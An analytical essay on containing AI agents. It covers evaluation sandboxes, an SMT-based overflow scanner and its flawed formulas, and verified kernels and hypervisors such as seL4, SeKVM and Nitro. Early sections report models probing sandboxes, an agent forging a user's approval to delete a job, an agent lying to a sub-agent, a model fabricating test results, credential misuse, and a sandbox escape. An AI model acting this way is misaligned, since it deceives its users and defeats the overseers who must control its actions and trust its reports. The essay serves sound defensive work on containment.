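In some of the riskiest work, developers remove behavioural safeguards. A model's refusal to write an exploit shows little about whether it could write one. Anthropic therefore ran its cybersecurity capability tests on Mythos 5.1 with all safeguards off. It says the underlying model's ability matters most for assessing risk, and that these results reflect what customers with special access can do. For some other tests, including its influence-campaign test of Claude Opus 5.5, it uses a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has little or no safety training.

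The tasks can closely resemble breaking out of a sandbox. ExploitGym, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, and several partners, contains 869 real vulnerabilities, of which 186 are in the Linux kernel. To succeed, an agent must run unauthorised code and read a secret outside the area it may use. A plain container relies on the kernel as its barrier, so the kernel tasks measure skill at breaking that barrier. In another test, Mythos 5.1 wrote working exploits for the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine in 245 of 250 trials, though the browser's own sandbox was not in place.

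During these tests, the model has no refusals or blocking classifiers. Anthropic's monitors read evaluation transcripts offline, so they can report an escape but only the sandbox can prevent one. Anthropic has found that models sometimes look for holes in a sandbox when they cannot finish a task inside it, and it wants more tests of such situations. An outside partner, not Anthropic's own tests, caught Fable 5.1 reading files outside its sandbox. A proof about a kernel or hypervisor would still hold in runs without refusals or blocking classifiers.

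### Harm through permitted channels

Even a perfect sandbox lets out whatever its policy permits. A chat service must deliver text to its users and a coding agent must deliver code, so much of the harm an AI system can do doesn't require an escape. Proofs of isolation can't prevent this kind of harm, and most of the protection against it comes from behavioural safeguards.

In an influence-campaign test against simulated targets, a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive, partly because the targets were not human. In a separate test, the model with its safety training intact helped write honest messaging for a social-media campaign but declined to make a posting schedule designed to make the accounts look like independent people. A network filter could not have distinguished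 the two requests, because both called for ordinary text.

Harmful advice does its damage through the text itself, so no theorem about memory or system calls could replace testing the model's responses. When Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 messages that suggested a risk of suicide or self-harm, the bare model responded safely to 99.30% of them, and the version on claude.ai responded safely to all of them. The set of prompts was limited, so it remains uncertain how either would respond to others.

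Code that a model writes does its harm after it leaves the sandbox, when a user runs it with the user's own access. In one session, an early version of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that the new opponent had won its test runs. The model could not run code and had made up the result. A proof about the sandbox would not expose a fault in the new code, though a proof about the code itself might. Training seems to have made false reports less common. On a shared set of training tasks, Anthropic's classifier found that the model's final report contradicted its actions in 0.59% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1.

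Agents can also misuse access they were deliberately given. At Anthropic, Fable 5.1 tried to free up computing capacity by deleting a job, which required the user's explicit approval. It fabricated a quotation in which the user approved the deletion. Sandboxing the agent would not have helped, because it already had the technical means to delete the job. In another case, it started a second agent and falsely told it that the instructions came directly from the user, who wanted a code review posted under their own name. A classifier that checks agents' actions blocked the command. Infobae reports that OpenAI's audits also found models using other people's credentials to finish tasks.

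OpenAI argues that checking each action separately is not enough for agents that work over long periods, because a series of allowed actions may lead to a bad outcome. A formal policy can track a series of actions, as the flag in the toy container did, but only if someone can define the bad outcome in terms the program can check. It is hard to define in those terms whether a user meant to approve a deletion. OpenAI instead turned failures from real use into tests, and found that models that improved on those tests also behaved more safely in deployment.

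## Solver searches for arithmetic flaws in C and C++ code

An SMT solver can determine, for every input at once, whether a multiplication in a hypervisor can wrap round. Blain (2026), in *Mythos and the Unverified Cage*, proposes that companies check the C and C++ code of a sandbox this way before they place a model inside it. His tool, COBALT, uses the solver Z3 to look for overflows and related faults, and any finding would block deployment until an engineer had resolved it.

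The search is automatic and uses few resources, and arithmetic faults are common enough in C to make it worthwhile. But Blain's evidence is much weaker than his phrase "formally proven" suggests. Z3 solves several of his formulas correctly, but they test conditions that don't matter.

### From a line of C to a formula

COBALT first uses libclang, a library from the Clang compiler, to parse the source into a tree of operations and their types. It then searches the tree for candidate operations, such as arithmetic, array indexing and type conversions. For each candidate, it writes a formula in which every input is a *bit vector*, a row of bits as wide as the C variable, and can have any value. Finally, Z3 tries to solve the formula within 60 seconds.

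Bit vectors wrap around on overflow, as a processor's registers do. Z3 typically gives each bit its own true-or-false variable and translates the arithmetic into the logic gates that a chip would use. It then searches for a setting of the variables that makes the formula true. One contradiction can rule out millions of settings at once, so Z3 does not have to try all four billion values of a 32-bit number.

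If the formula describes a fault, the answer *sat* (satisfiable) means that some values cause the fault, and Z3 supplies an example, called a *witness*. The answer *unsat* means that no values do. Blain calls an unsat answer a proof certificate, but he used Z3's default settings, which return only the word "unsat". Z3 needs an extra option to produce a proof that another program could check, so his readers have to trust Z3.

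His clearest example reserves memory for `n` elements:

```c
uint8_t *buf = malloc((uint32_t)n * element_size);
```

Suppose that each element takes 16 bytes. Z3's witness is an element count of 0x2222221e (572,662,302 in decimal). Multiplying it by 16 gives 9,162,596,832 bytes, which wraps in 32 bits to 572,662,240. The program receives about a sixteenth of the memory it needs, and a loop that fills the array will run past the end of the block after about 36 million elements.

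A single comparison fixes this by rejecting any `n` above 2²⁸ − 1. The largest possible product is then 2³² − 16, which fits, and Z3 returns `unsat`, meaning that no input can trigger the fault.

The engineer still has to express "the product wraps" correctly. *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026), an earlier study with COBALT, tests whether the wrapped product is smaller than `n`. This test is reliable for addition, because a wrapped sum is always smaller than either of the numbers added, but a wrapped product can be larger than `n`. For example, 300,000,000 times 16 wraps to 505,032,704. If earlier code restricted `n` to between 300 and 500 million, every multiplication would wrap and the solver would still return unsat. It would be safer to compute the product in 64 bits, where it cannot wrap, and check whether it exceeds 2³² − 1.

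The formula also has to use the right number of bits. *Broken by Default* covers 3,500 programs written by seven language models and reports witnesses for 1,055 findings. One typical flaw, found in code from all seven models, is `malloc(n * sizeof(int))`. The study models this in 32 bits and gives `n` = 2³⁰ + 1 as an example witness. But on an ordinary 64-bit machine, `sizeof` produces a 64-bit number, and C widens an `int` to 64 bits before multiplying. The product, 4,294,967,300, does not wrap, and the program requests over four gigabytes. The witness therefore causes an overflow on a 32-bit device but not on most servers.

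Running the code would expose such mistakes, but Blain and Noiseux did so for only seven of their findings. Six produced faults, four of them memory faults in C. In one of those four, the requested memory allocation was too large, whereas a wrapped product would normally make it too small.

### Four findings in working software

In March and April 2026, Blain applied COBALT to four open-source projects. The most convincing result came from Eclipse Mosquitto, a broker that passes messages between connected devices. Part of its code reads a list of records, each starting with three bytes that include its length. A 16-bit counter tracks how many bytes remain. For each record, the code subtracts three plus the stated length from the counter without checking that the record fits in the remaining bytes.

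Z3's witness has one byte remaining and a record with a stated length of five bytes. One minus three minus five is −7, which wraps to 65,529, so the loop keeps reading into whatever bytes follow. If one configuration option is turned on, those bytes can overwrite the client's username. Blain reported the flaw on 17 April, and an Eclipse maintainer acknowledged it three days later. When the paper came out, the flaw's CVE number, its identifier in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, was still pending.

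In the second project, an encryption library for small devices called wolfSSL, COBALT found 11 instances of one flaw. The library's code for ML-DSA, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, packs several small numbers into one 32-bit word by shifting each to the left. The code stores these numbers, which range from 0 to 43, as signed integers. Shifting a number by 30 places multiplies it by 2³⁰, so any number above 1 exceeds the maximum for a signed 32-bit integer, and C leaves the result undefined. The code converts the result to an unsigned type, but only after the shift.

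A wolfSSL developer confirmed the report on the day it arrived, 27 March. The fix went into version 5.9.1, released on 8 April, and wolfSSL's release announcement mentions it. The change list in FreeBSD's *security/wolfssl* puts the fix under cryptography updates, not vulnerabilities. Blain also describes the flaw as undefined behaviour with no confirmed security impact.

The same kind of fault occurs in code that sandboxes rely on. Law (2026), in *[PATCH 0/2] lib/bch*, fixed two signed shifts in an error-correction routine of the Linux kernel. Law's first patch changed `1` to `1u`, which makes the number unsigned. Law noted that a compiler setting already keeps the kernel's shifts from going wrong. Such a fault can stay harmless for years and then become harmful when someone changes the compiler or its settings.

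The other two projects were NASA flight software. The Core Flight Executive (cFE) converts a resource's identifier to `unsigned long`, which has 32 bits on many small processors. On those processors, the conversion would keep only the lower 32 bits, so 2³² would become zero and 2³² + 5 would become 5. Two resources could then end up with the same identifier. Blain writes, incorrectly, that every identifier with a non-zero upper half becomes zero. The finding matters only if software built for those processors stores identifiers in more than 32 bits, which the formula assumes. Blain sent NASA six findings on 20 April, and the paper lists them as still in disclosure.

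F Prime is a software framework from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory that flew on the Mars helicopter Ingenuity. One of its commands compares two equal-sized blocks of data at the top of a stack, an area of memory where a program adds and removes items at one end. Before comparing them, the code checks that the stack holds at least twice the block size. Z3 found a block size of 0x80000001, a little over two billion, that defeats this check. Doubling it in 32 bits gives 2, so the check passes on a nearly empty stack and the comparison reads far outside it. Blain reported this on 22 April, again with a CVE number pending.

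### The check one line earlier

F Prime's source is public, so anyone can look at the code around the multiplication. A later copy, in NASA JPL's *F´ Flight Software*, contains two checks, which look like this in simplified form:

```c
if (size > MAX_STACK_SIZE / 2) return ERROR;
if (stack_size < size * 2) return ERROR;
```

The formula covers only the second line. The first line rejects a size of two billion before the program multiplies anything.

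A comment between the two lines reads "Now safe to compute size * 2". Blain quotes the same comment from the version he scanned and calls it wrong, because nothing protects the multiplication itself. But "now" makes sense only if something before it made the multiplication safe. This suggests that the first check was already there in April and that COBALT raised a false alarm. Alternatively, NASA may have added the check in response to his report. The formula would return sat in either case, because it does not include the earlier line.

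Blain acknowledges that his formulas are minimal versions of the suspicious arithmetic and leave out guards elsewhere in the code, compiler behaviour and the effects of other functions. He has not measured how often COBALT raises false alarms in large programs, yet he offers the case studies as evidence of precision, which depends on that rate.

He also writes that the receiving teams acknowledged every report and rejected none. His table records a positive response to only two of the four reports, from wolfSSL and Eclipse. NASA received its two reports in the month the paper appeared, so the lack of rejections means little. In the table he also mentions more than 1,055 additional findings in production software, but 1,055 is the number of findings with witnesses in *Broken by Default*, which examined programs written by language models.

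False alarms would be a serious problem for a tool that blocks deployment. If COBALT flagged one in every thousand lines of the Linux kernel, engineers would have tens of thousands of findings to examine, and the guard that makes a flagged line harmless may be in a different file. Engineers would soon be tempted to dismiss findings without reading them.

Blain does not measure how many faults COBALT misses either. The wolfSSL release that included his fix also corrected other arithmetic faults. FreeBSD lists 22 vulnerabilities for the release and describes two as integer underflows, one in reading certificates and one in decrypting messages. Solar Designer (2026), in *wolfSSL 5.9.1 CVE and non-CVE fixes*, credits other researchers with finding both. COBALT did not overlook them, since Blain had scanned only one file. Another fault, which had no CVE number, was a memory overflow that occurred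 when the code added 64-bit lengths into a 32-bit total.

Most of the other vulnerabilities, however, were mishandled buffers or missing security checks. The most severe let wolfSSL accept signatures on digests (short fingerprints of a message) that were too small to be secure. Agarwal (2026), in *wolfSSL ML-DSA*, found a serious flaw in the file that Blain had scanned. The signing function released about 50 kilobytes of memory without erasing the private signing material in it. Other code in the same program could then receive that memory and use its contents to forge signatures. A search for arithmetic faults would not find this flaw, because no calculation goes wrong.

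None of the four projects is sandbox software, and Blain reports no scan of QEMU, KVM or any container runtime. The Mosquitto flaw is still relevant, because a virtual network card also reads lengths that an untrusted party supplies. Running COBALT on QEMU's device code and counting how many findings were real would be straightforward, and the result would be far better evidence of COBALT's value for containment than the results from two pieces of spacecraft software.

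### Answers that would be the same for any code

Blain prints many of his formulas in full, so readers can check whether they express his claims. For wolfSSL, he gives one that should find the faulty shifts and another that should prove that the fix removes them.

The first tests whether a number from 0 to 43, shifted left by 30 places, can exceed the signed maximum of 2³¹ − 1. Z3 carries out the shift in 32 bits, so only the lowest two bits of the number survive. The result exceeds the maximum only if the second-lowest bit is 1, which is true of 22 of the 44 numbers (2, 3, 6, 7 and so on up to 43). Shifting 4 is also undefined in C, because 4 times 2³⁰ is too large for a signed 32-bit integer, but the test misses this case because Z3's 32-bit result is 0.

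The text correctly states that 42 of the 44 numbers cause the fault, but that count must come from the rules of C, because the formula gives 22. If earlier code allowed only the numbers 0, 1, 4 and 5, the solver would return unsat even though two of them still cause undefined behaviour. Storing the number in 64 bits before shifting it fixes the formula, which then gives 42.

The second formula tests whether the shifted value can exceed 0xFFFFFFFF, the largest number that 32 bits can hold. No 32-bit value can, so Z3 would return unsat for the repaired code, the faulty code and any other code that produces a 32-bit number. The result therefore proves nothing about wolfSSL. The formula also omits the conversion that wolfSSL's developers added, and it could not represent that conversion because Z3's bit vectors have no sign.

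The fix is sound because shifting an unsigned number in C discards the bits that do not fit, as long as the shift is smaller than the number's width. The solver could instead have been useful for checking whether the packed word contains the bits that the signature scheme requires.

The same difficulty affects the paper's central theorem, which concerns TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic. The theorem is based on an old fault that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos found in the OpenBSD operating system. TCP gives each byte of a connection a 32-bit sequence number, which returns to 0 after 4,294,967,295. Ordinary comparison would put the bytes with those two numbers in the wrong order, so TCP software instead treats *a* as earlier than *b* if *a* − *b*, wrapped to 32 bits, is at least 2³¹.

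Blain asks Z3 for three sequence numbers where the first is earlier than the second and the second is earlier than the third. Z3 finds some, and he presents this as a formal demonstration that the conditions for the overflow can occur. But the numbers 1, 5 and 10 also meet both conditions. The theorem establishes only that three sequence numbers can be in order, which must be possible in any working version of TCP.

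In Z3's witness, the first and third numbers are both 0 and the second is 2³¹. Because 2³¹ is exactly halfway round the circle from 0, it counts as both later and earlier than 0. A formula to find only such cases would require the first and third numbers to be equal. It would have one solution for each starting point and would exclude ordinary cases like 1, 5 and 10. The surrounding code would still determine whether an attacker can make OpenBSD act on such a number.

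Blain also ran COBALT on OpenBSD's current TCP code. It flagged a line that subtracts an incoming packet's sequence number from the expected one and stores the result as a signed integer. Z3 confirmed that the difference can be exactly 2³¹. Blain then added a guard that requires the difference to be below 2³¹. With the guard in place, Z3 necessarily returned unsat because the guard excludes 2³¹.

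This result is slightly informative because the answer depends on the guard, but the guard would break TCP. Suppose the program expects byte 1,000 and a packet arrives early, starting at byte 2,000. The difference is −1,000, which wraps to 4,294,966,296, so the guard would reject an ordinary packet. A solver can confirm that a change removes a fault without detecting that it also stops the program from working.

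Engineers can catch a completely empty proof by running the same query on the unrepaired code. If Z3 returns unsat for both versions, the repair did not produce that result. Blain's second wolfSSL formula would fail this test. The planted mistakes in Moon and Varshney's pipeline served a similar purpose.

### The claim about the Mythos escape

The "unverified cage" of the paper's title is the test sandbox that Mythos escaped from in an exercise that Anthropic made public in April 2026. Blain argues that COBALT would have been expected to find the flaw beforehand if the sandbox's source was C or C++ that libclang could parse, the escape used an integer overflow, and COBALT's patterns cover that form of overflow. He states that he has not seen the sandbox's code, that Anthropic has not described the flaw, and that the idea of an overflow comes from unverified secondary accounts.

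The three assumptions nearly guarantee the conclusion, because together they describe a flaw of the kind COBALT looks for, in code it can read. Blain denies that the argument is circular. He points out that he designed the patterns before the incident and that COBALT later flagged OpenBSD's TCP code without adjustment. The first point is reasonable, but it shows only that he did not tailor the tool to this case. The second is weak, because the pattern COBALT flagged is the normal way to compare sequence numbers. Neither point makes it more likely that the escape involved an overflow.

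Even if it did, the scan would have listed the decisive finding among all the others. Somebody at Anthropic would have had to recognise it as genuine, and the chance of that depends on the false-alarm rate, which Blain did not measure.

Blain has a commercial interest in the conclusion. He and Noiseux founded Cobalt AI, and the paper invites readers to contact him about verification work. It proposes three further layers, which would check an agent's actions against a policy, filter its output and log what it does. He has written code for them but has not finished testing them as containment for an AI. He concedes that the action check and the output filter might no longer constrain an agent that had already escaped.

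### Checking the program itself

Most of these problems arise because COBALT replaces a program with a small formula about one expression. Bounded model checking instead builds its formula from the program's code, including the guards. CBMC, the C Bounded Model Checker, is the best-known tool of this kind for C.

To check a C version of the F Prime command, an engineer would write a *harness*, a short program that calls the code with arbitrary inputs. The harness would allow any block size and any stack size up to the maximum. CBMC translates every statement into logic and gives a variable a new name each time its value changes, so the formula can distinguish old values from new ones. It adds a check at each memory access for whether the access could fall outside its block, and it can also check whether arithmetic could overflow.

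The first check in the F Prime code then becomes part of the formula, so a block size of two billion never reaches the multiplication and CBMC finds no fault. If someone deleted that check, CBMC would report a failure and list the steps that lead from the input to the bad read. The engineer would not have to identify suspicious expressions in advance.

Loops are harder to check because they may run too many times to unroll. Each Mosquitto record takes up at least three bytes, and a 16-bit length allows up to 65,535 bytes, so the loop could run 21,845 times. The engineer might therefore limit the list to 12 bytes, or at most four records. CBMC can then check that no run needs a fifth pass, a test called an *unwinding assertion*. If that succeeds, the result covers every list of up to 12 bytes. The limit would not hide the Mosquitto flaw, because a single record is enough to trigger it.

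Harnesses can produce empty proofs too. If the harness assumes that the block size is at most half the maximum, the F Prime code passes even without its first check. If two assumptions contradict each other, no run satisfies both, and CBMC reports that every property holds. Engineers can guard against this by using the tool to check whether any run reaches a particular line. If none does, the checks after that line pass only because they are never reached.

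Amazon Web Services has applied CBMC to its own C code. In *Model Checking Boot Code from AWS Data Centers* (2018), Cook, Khazem and colleagues proved memory safety for the first code that runs when a server in an AWS data centre starts. They had to extend CBMC because boot code controls devices by reading and writing fixed memory addresses, and its layout in memory depends on a separate file, the linker script. A formula about a single expression would not include the device accesses or the memory layout. Their proof rules out accesses outside the permitted memory but does not show that the code starts the right system.

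*Code-Level Model Checking in the Software Development Workflow* (Chong, Cook and colleagues, 2020) describes how this became routine at AWS. Developers write harnesses for individual functions, and the checks run again when the code changes. One program checked this way is AWS C Common, a library of basic data structures that other AWS C software uses.

Kani, which AWS also develops, uses CBMC to check Rust code. The Kani project's *Using Kani to Validate Security Boundaries in AWS Firecracker* (2023) covers two parts of Firecracker, the small virtual machine monitor behind AWS Lambda. Kani found five bugs in the first part, the rate limiter, which keeps a guest from taking more than its share of disk and network capacity. The most significant was a rounding error that let a guest exceed its limit by up to 0.01%. The second part handles the shared-memory queues that a guest uses to send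 requests to its virtual devices. A guest could place a queue so that it overlapped a region reserved for devices, which made Firecracker crash during start-up.

Neither bug would have let a guest escape, but both were in code exposed to an untrusted guest, and AWS's ordinary tests had not found them. The harnesses cover selected Rust functions, so they don't verify the C code of KVM or the host's Linux kernel. Kani also treats the code as a single thread, so it does not normally check what happens when a guest with several processors changes a request while Firecracker is still reading it.

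Checking one function at a time also leaves assumptions about its callers unchecked. A harness for a function that copies data usually assumes that the caller supplies a valid buffer and the correct length. The result holds only if every caller does so. A harness for each caller will in turn rest on assumptions about that caller's own callers. The chain of assumptions ends only at the system calls or device requests that an untrusted program can make directly, where the code must handle any input.

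## Kernels and hypervisors proved correct

To check such assumptions down to the system calls, engineers have to verify a whole kernel instead of selected functions. Linux is far too large for that, so some teams have written much smaller kernels, and others have moved the code that separates virtual machines out of a large hypervisor and into a small core. Several teams have completed such proofs for C or Rust code. The proofs differ in how close they come to the hardware and in which security properties they cover. A proof that one virtual machine's data is protected from other virtual machines does not necessarily show that an AI agent cannot reach the internet.

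### seL4, from policy to machine code

On 29 July 2009, researchers in Sydney finished proving that seL4's C code meets its specification. seL4 is a *microkernel*, a kernel containing only the functions that need full control of the processor. File systems, network code and device drivers run outside it as ordinary processes. In *seL4*, Heiser (2026) puts the kernel at 10,000 to 12,000 lines, about a thousandth of the size of a mainstream operating system.

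A program on seL4 can use an object, such as a page of memory or a channel to another process, only if it holds a *capability* for that object. A capability is a token, kept by the kernel, that refers to one object and records what the holder may do with it. If an agent's program has no capability for a channel to the network driver, it cannot send the driver a message.

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* sets out the chain of proofs that makes up the guarantee. The chain starts with three security properties. *Integrity* means that a program cannot change data without authorisation, *confidentiality* that it cannot learn data without authorisation, and *availability* that it cannot interfere with other programs' access to resources. The chain then runs down through the specification of the system calls, a more detailed design, the C code and finally the machine code.

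A single system call shows how these fit together. Suppose a manager process on a 32-bit Arm processor looks after the memory set aside for one agent's programs. seL4 leaves processes to manage free memory. To get usable pages, the manager gives the kernel a capability for some free memory and asks the kernel to "retype" that memory, here as 256 pages of 16 megabytes each.

The processor switches into kernel mode, and a short assembly routine, which the proof assumes is correct, saves the manager's registers. The machine code that runs next came from a C compiler. An automatic tool has proved that it does what the C code does, so nobody has to trust the compiler. However, the tool relies partly on SMT solvers, whose results the developers consider weaker evidence than a proof in Isabelle/HOL.

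The C code has to check that the manager has enough free memory. If a careless programmer multiplied 256 by 16,777,216 in 32 bits, the product, 2³², would wrap to zero, and the check would pass even if the manager had only one free megabyte. The kernel would then allocate memory that belongs to someone else.

The specification describes the same call without pointers or 32-bit products. If the requested pages fit in the free memory, the kernel creates them and gives the manager capabilities for them. Otherwise it returns an error. The carelessly written C code would create pages where the specification requires an error, so the engineers could not complete the refinement proof.

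The integrity proof uses only the specification. It shows that a system call changes only what the access policy allows the caller to change. In this case, the new pages come from the manager's own memory, so the call obeys the policy. The machine code behaves as the specification allows, so the call also obeys the policy when the processor runs it.

Retyping also limits the damage an agent can do by starting thousands of programs. The kernel needs memory to keep track of each program, and the manager has to supply that memory from its own share. According to Heiser, a process therefore cannot use up the memory that another part of the system needs.

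### Why correct code has no buffer overflows

The proof of functional correctness also rules out buffer overflows and null-pointer errors, without a separate proof for each. The model of C in Isabelle/HOL attaches a condition to every operation that could have undefined behaviour. For example, a pointer must be non-null and refer to an object of the right type when the program reads through it, and an array index must be within bounds. If a condition fails, the modelled program enters a failure state that nothing in the specification matches. To prove refinement, the engineers must therefore show that every condition holds whenever the program reaches it.

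Kernel proofs usually rely on invariants. For example, when the kernel chooses the next thread to run, it may follow a pointer stored in a queue. The pointer is safe if every entry in the queue refers to a live thread and every system call keeps it that way. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proof Implies* points out that programmers can leave out some run-time checks once such facts are proved.

The wrapped multiplication is a different kind of fault, because wrapping an unsigned number is legal in C and the conditions on undefined behaviour do not exclude it. The proof excludes it because it would make the kernel do something the specification forbids. If an unsigned number wraps without affecting the result, the proof can still succeed, whereas a pattern search like Blain's COBALT may report the line as a fault.

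These theorems do not protect a badly configured system. The integrity theorem requires that isolated components have no write access to each other. The confidentiality theorem applies between *domains*, which are groups of threads that take turns on the processor on a fixed schedule. If an engineer put an agent and a hospital database in the same domain, the theorem would not rule out the agent learning about the patients. For some builds, developers can specify which components may access what, and a verified program sets up exactly that access when the system starts.

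### Which builds have which proofs

These results apply to particular builds for particular processors. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with later completions announced in its *seL4 News*.

| Build of seL4 | Verified with virtual machines? | Completed proofs |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm, standard | No | Functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality, machine code, system set-up |
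| 32-bit Arm, hypervisor | Yes | Functional correctness |
| 64-bit Arm, hypervisor | Yes | Functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality |
| 64-bit RISC-V | No | Functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality |
| 64-bit RISC-V, real-time extensions | No | Functional correctness |
| 64-bit x86 | No | Functional correctness |

Heiser says the machine-code check is linked to formal models of both Arm and RISC-V processors, but the Foundation lists it only for the standard 32-bit Arm build. For the other builds in the table, the guarantee also depends on the compiler being correct. Heiser's team uses GCC, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of code and, he thinks, probably has bugs.

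The 64-bit Arm build is the most relevant to agents, because it can run a whole guest operating system and now has the security proofs. Proofcraft, a company founded by leaders of the original verification, completed the last of these proofs, which covers confidentiality, in 2026. Barry (2026), who works there, explains that virtual processors required new proof techniques. A virtual processor's contents may remain in physical registers after the kernel switches to another program, so the proof has to show that the next program can't learn anything from them.

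Even this build falls well short of what a cloud server needs. Heiser notes that the proofs cover only a single processor core, whereas Amazon's Graviton5 server chip has 192. Most servers use x86 processors, for which seL4 has neither security proofs nor a verified hypervisor mode.

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* also states that the proofs require any device other than the processor that accesses memory directly to behave properly. A network card normally writes incoming packets straight into memory, which is called *direct memory access* (DMA). If its driver gave it the wrong address, the card could overwrite the kernel. An IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which memory each device can reach, can prevent this, but the proofs do not cover the IOMMU in any verified build. The driver therefore needs its own proof or has to be trusted.

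The proofs also assume that about 340 lines of assembly, 1,200 lines of start-up code and the management of the processor's caches are correct. The Foundation reports no functional-correctness defects in the verified code since 2009, but it reports small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel. The confidentiality theorem covers data stored in the kernel but not what a program can infer from timing. *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, June 2026) describes remaining obstacles to a proof about timing.

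### A small core inside Linux KVM

A company that moved its agents to seL4 would have to supply nearly everything that Linux provides. Heiser calls seL4 "the assembly language of OSes" because it has no file system, networking or device drivers. A team at Columbia University instead kept Linux and changed which part of it the virtual machines have to rely on. *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes the result, SeKVM.

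Li and colleagues started from the Arm version of KVM. KVM and the Linux kernel around it contain more than two million lines of code, all of which could normally read any guest's memory. They split this code into two parts. KCore, with 3,400 lines of C and 400 of assembly, runs at the processor's higher privilege level. KServ contains everything else, including the host's Linux kernel. KServ still provides the virtual devices and other complex features, but KCore controls the tables that map each guest to its memory and blocks KServ from accessing a guest's private pages.

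The proof treats KServ the way Moon and Varshney treat an AI. It makes no assumptions about KServ's behaviour, so the result holds even if an attacker controls the host's entire Linux kernel. The team had to verify only KCore to prove that no guest and no part of Linux can read or alter another guest's private data.

KCore runs on several processors at once, which makes refinement harder. The proof of CertiKOS, an earlier verified kernel from Yale University, handles concurrency by using layers, each of which relies only on the specification of the layer below. Li and colleagues built on this approach but found that it could miss a leak.

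Suppose guest A should receive page 7, which is free, while page 8 holds guest B's secrets. A faulty version of KCore locks A's memory table, writes 8 into it, corrects the entry to 7 and releases the lock. The table is correct before and after the update, so the code passes a proof that compares only those two states. But A has a second virtual processor, and the hardware looks up addresses in the table without waiting for the lock, so A can briefly read B's page.

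Li and colleagues strengthened the refinement to exclude such leaks, so that it keeps every write to shared data that another processor might observe. The proof fails for the faulty version because that version makes two visible writes where the specification has one.

The proof also has to allow some information out. A guest that saves a file passes data to KServ's virtual disk, and that data depends on the guest's secrets even if the guest encrypts it first. Strict noninterference would forbid this, so in the proof a *data oracle* replaces the encrypted data with a number that does not depend on the secrets. (This is unrelated to the oracle that represents an AI.) Any remaining flow would be unintentional, and the proof shows that there is none. The substitution is reasonable only if the encryption is sound, because the proof never examines what an attacker could learn from the real data.

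Li and colleagues found various bugs in their first version of KCore. They found most of them during the noninterference proofs, after the code matched its specification, because the specification itself was insecure. This is strong evidence that functional correctness is not enough for isolation, since the people who wrote the specification were trying to make it secure.

SeKVM runs unmodified guest operating systems and supports most of KVM's usual features. Li and colleagues describe its slowdown on real applications as modest. They assume that the compiler, the proof assistant Coq and their model of the machine are correct, and their proof does not cover side channels such as timing.

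For an AI company, however, the larger problem is that the theorem covers only the guests' data. Suppose an agent breaks out of its virtual machine through a bug in KServ's virtual network card and takes over the host's Linux kernel. It still cannot read the hospital database in the next virtual machine, but it now controls the host's network connection and can contact any machine the host can reach. The company would need a second barrier outside the host to keep the agent off the internet.

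seL4 can contain the same kind of break-out. Each virtual machine has its own monitor, which runs as an ordinary process. An agent that took over the monitor would gain only the monitor's capabilities, so it could reach the network driver only if the monitor already had a channel to it.

### The AWS Nitro Isolation Engine

Amazon Web Services has made a similar split in its commercial cloud. The Nitro Isolation Engine, which became generally available in June 2026, sits beneath the much larger Nitro Hypervisor on servers with Graviton5 processors. The hypervisor still creates virtual machines, schedules them and moves them between servers. Saidi explains in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the hypervisor must now send the engine a request for any operation on a guest's memory, registers or devices, and the engine checks each request before carrying it out.

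AWS wrote the engine from scratch in Rust, with verification in mind, and proved its properties in Isabelle/HOL. The results therefore don't apply to KVM, QEMU or any other C code. According to Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*, the team used a subset of Rust called μRust, which leaves out features such as dynamic dispatch, where a program decides at run time which function a call will reach.

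Each function has a *contract* that states what must be true before it runs and what will be true afterwards. One contract covers a virtual processor's request to switch on a processor that is already running. The engine must return the error `AlreadyOn` and leave everything else unchanged, which rules out a stray write to another guest's memory.

To prove a contract, the tools work backwards through the code and calculate the *weakest precondition*, which is the least that must be true beforehand for the code to run correctly. For the sum `x + y`, the result must, among other things, fit in its storage. If a Rust version of the faulty network card computed `offset + len`, the engineer would have to prove that the sum fits in 32 bits. She could not, because the guest may send any two numbers, so she would have to rewrite the check. The contracts also require every function to finish, so a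 guest cannot make a verified function run forever.

The confidentiality theorem is a step-by-step form of noninterference. If two machine states look the same to an observer, they must still look the same after any step, apart from information released under the policy. The theorem also covers the fault of a device passing one guest's old data to the next, because the engine has to clear memory before reusing it. Under the integrity theorem, operations on one virtual machine do not affect the private state of another.

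*Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) announced the project with about 260,000 lines of models and proofs. By mid-2026 there were about 330,000. The number of lines is a poor measure of how much of the engine the proof covers.

Mulligan wrote that the engine behaves as specified "for all operations", but a 2026 conference abstract by AWS's own team, Chong, Dockins and colleagues, gives a narrower list. The proofs cover the main calls for managing virtual machines, the power controls, various utility calls and part of the code that handles a guest's failed memory accesses. They do not yet cover device management or the virtual interrupt controller, which delivers signals from devices to guests. Device management is very important for isolation because a device assigned to the wrong guest could read or write that guest's memory directly. Saidi therefore claims more than AWS has proved when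 he calls Nitro "the first formally verified cloud hypervisor", since AWS has verified much of one critical component.

The high-level specification represents each call to the engine as a single, indivisible step, but the real code runs on many cores at once. Mulligan reports separate proofs, in two other tools, that the engine's locks work correctly. In the faulty version of KCore, the lock worked but the leak still happened, because the hardware read the table while the software held the lock. To rule out such leaks, AWS needs an argument that covers what the hardware can read during each step. Amazon Science leaves concurrent code to later posts.

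AWS assumes that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. The standard 32-bit Arm build of seL4 does not need the compiler assumption, but it is much simpler and runs no virtual machines.

Outsiders can inspect some of this work. Presentation slides from AWS (2026) list a whitepaper on the engine as open for public review. AWS has also published AutoCorrode, the library of logic and proof tools it used, but the library does not contain the theorems about the engine. At the June launch, Saidi wrote that AWS planned to make the source code and proofs available to third parties. Without access to both, a customer has to trust AWS about what the theorems state and whether Isabelle accepted them.

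### xv6 on a model of the whole computer

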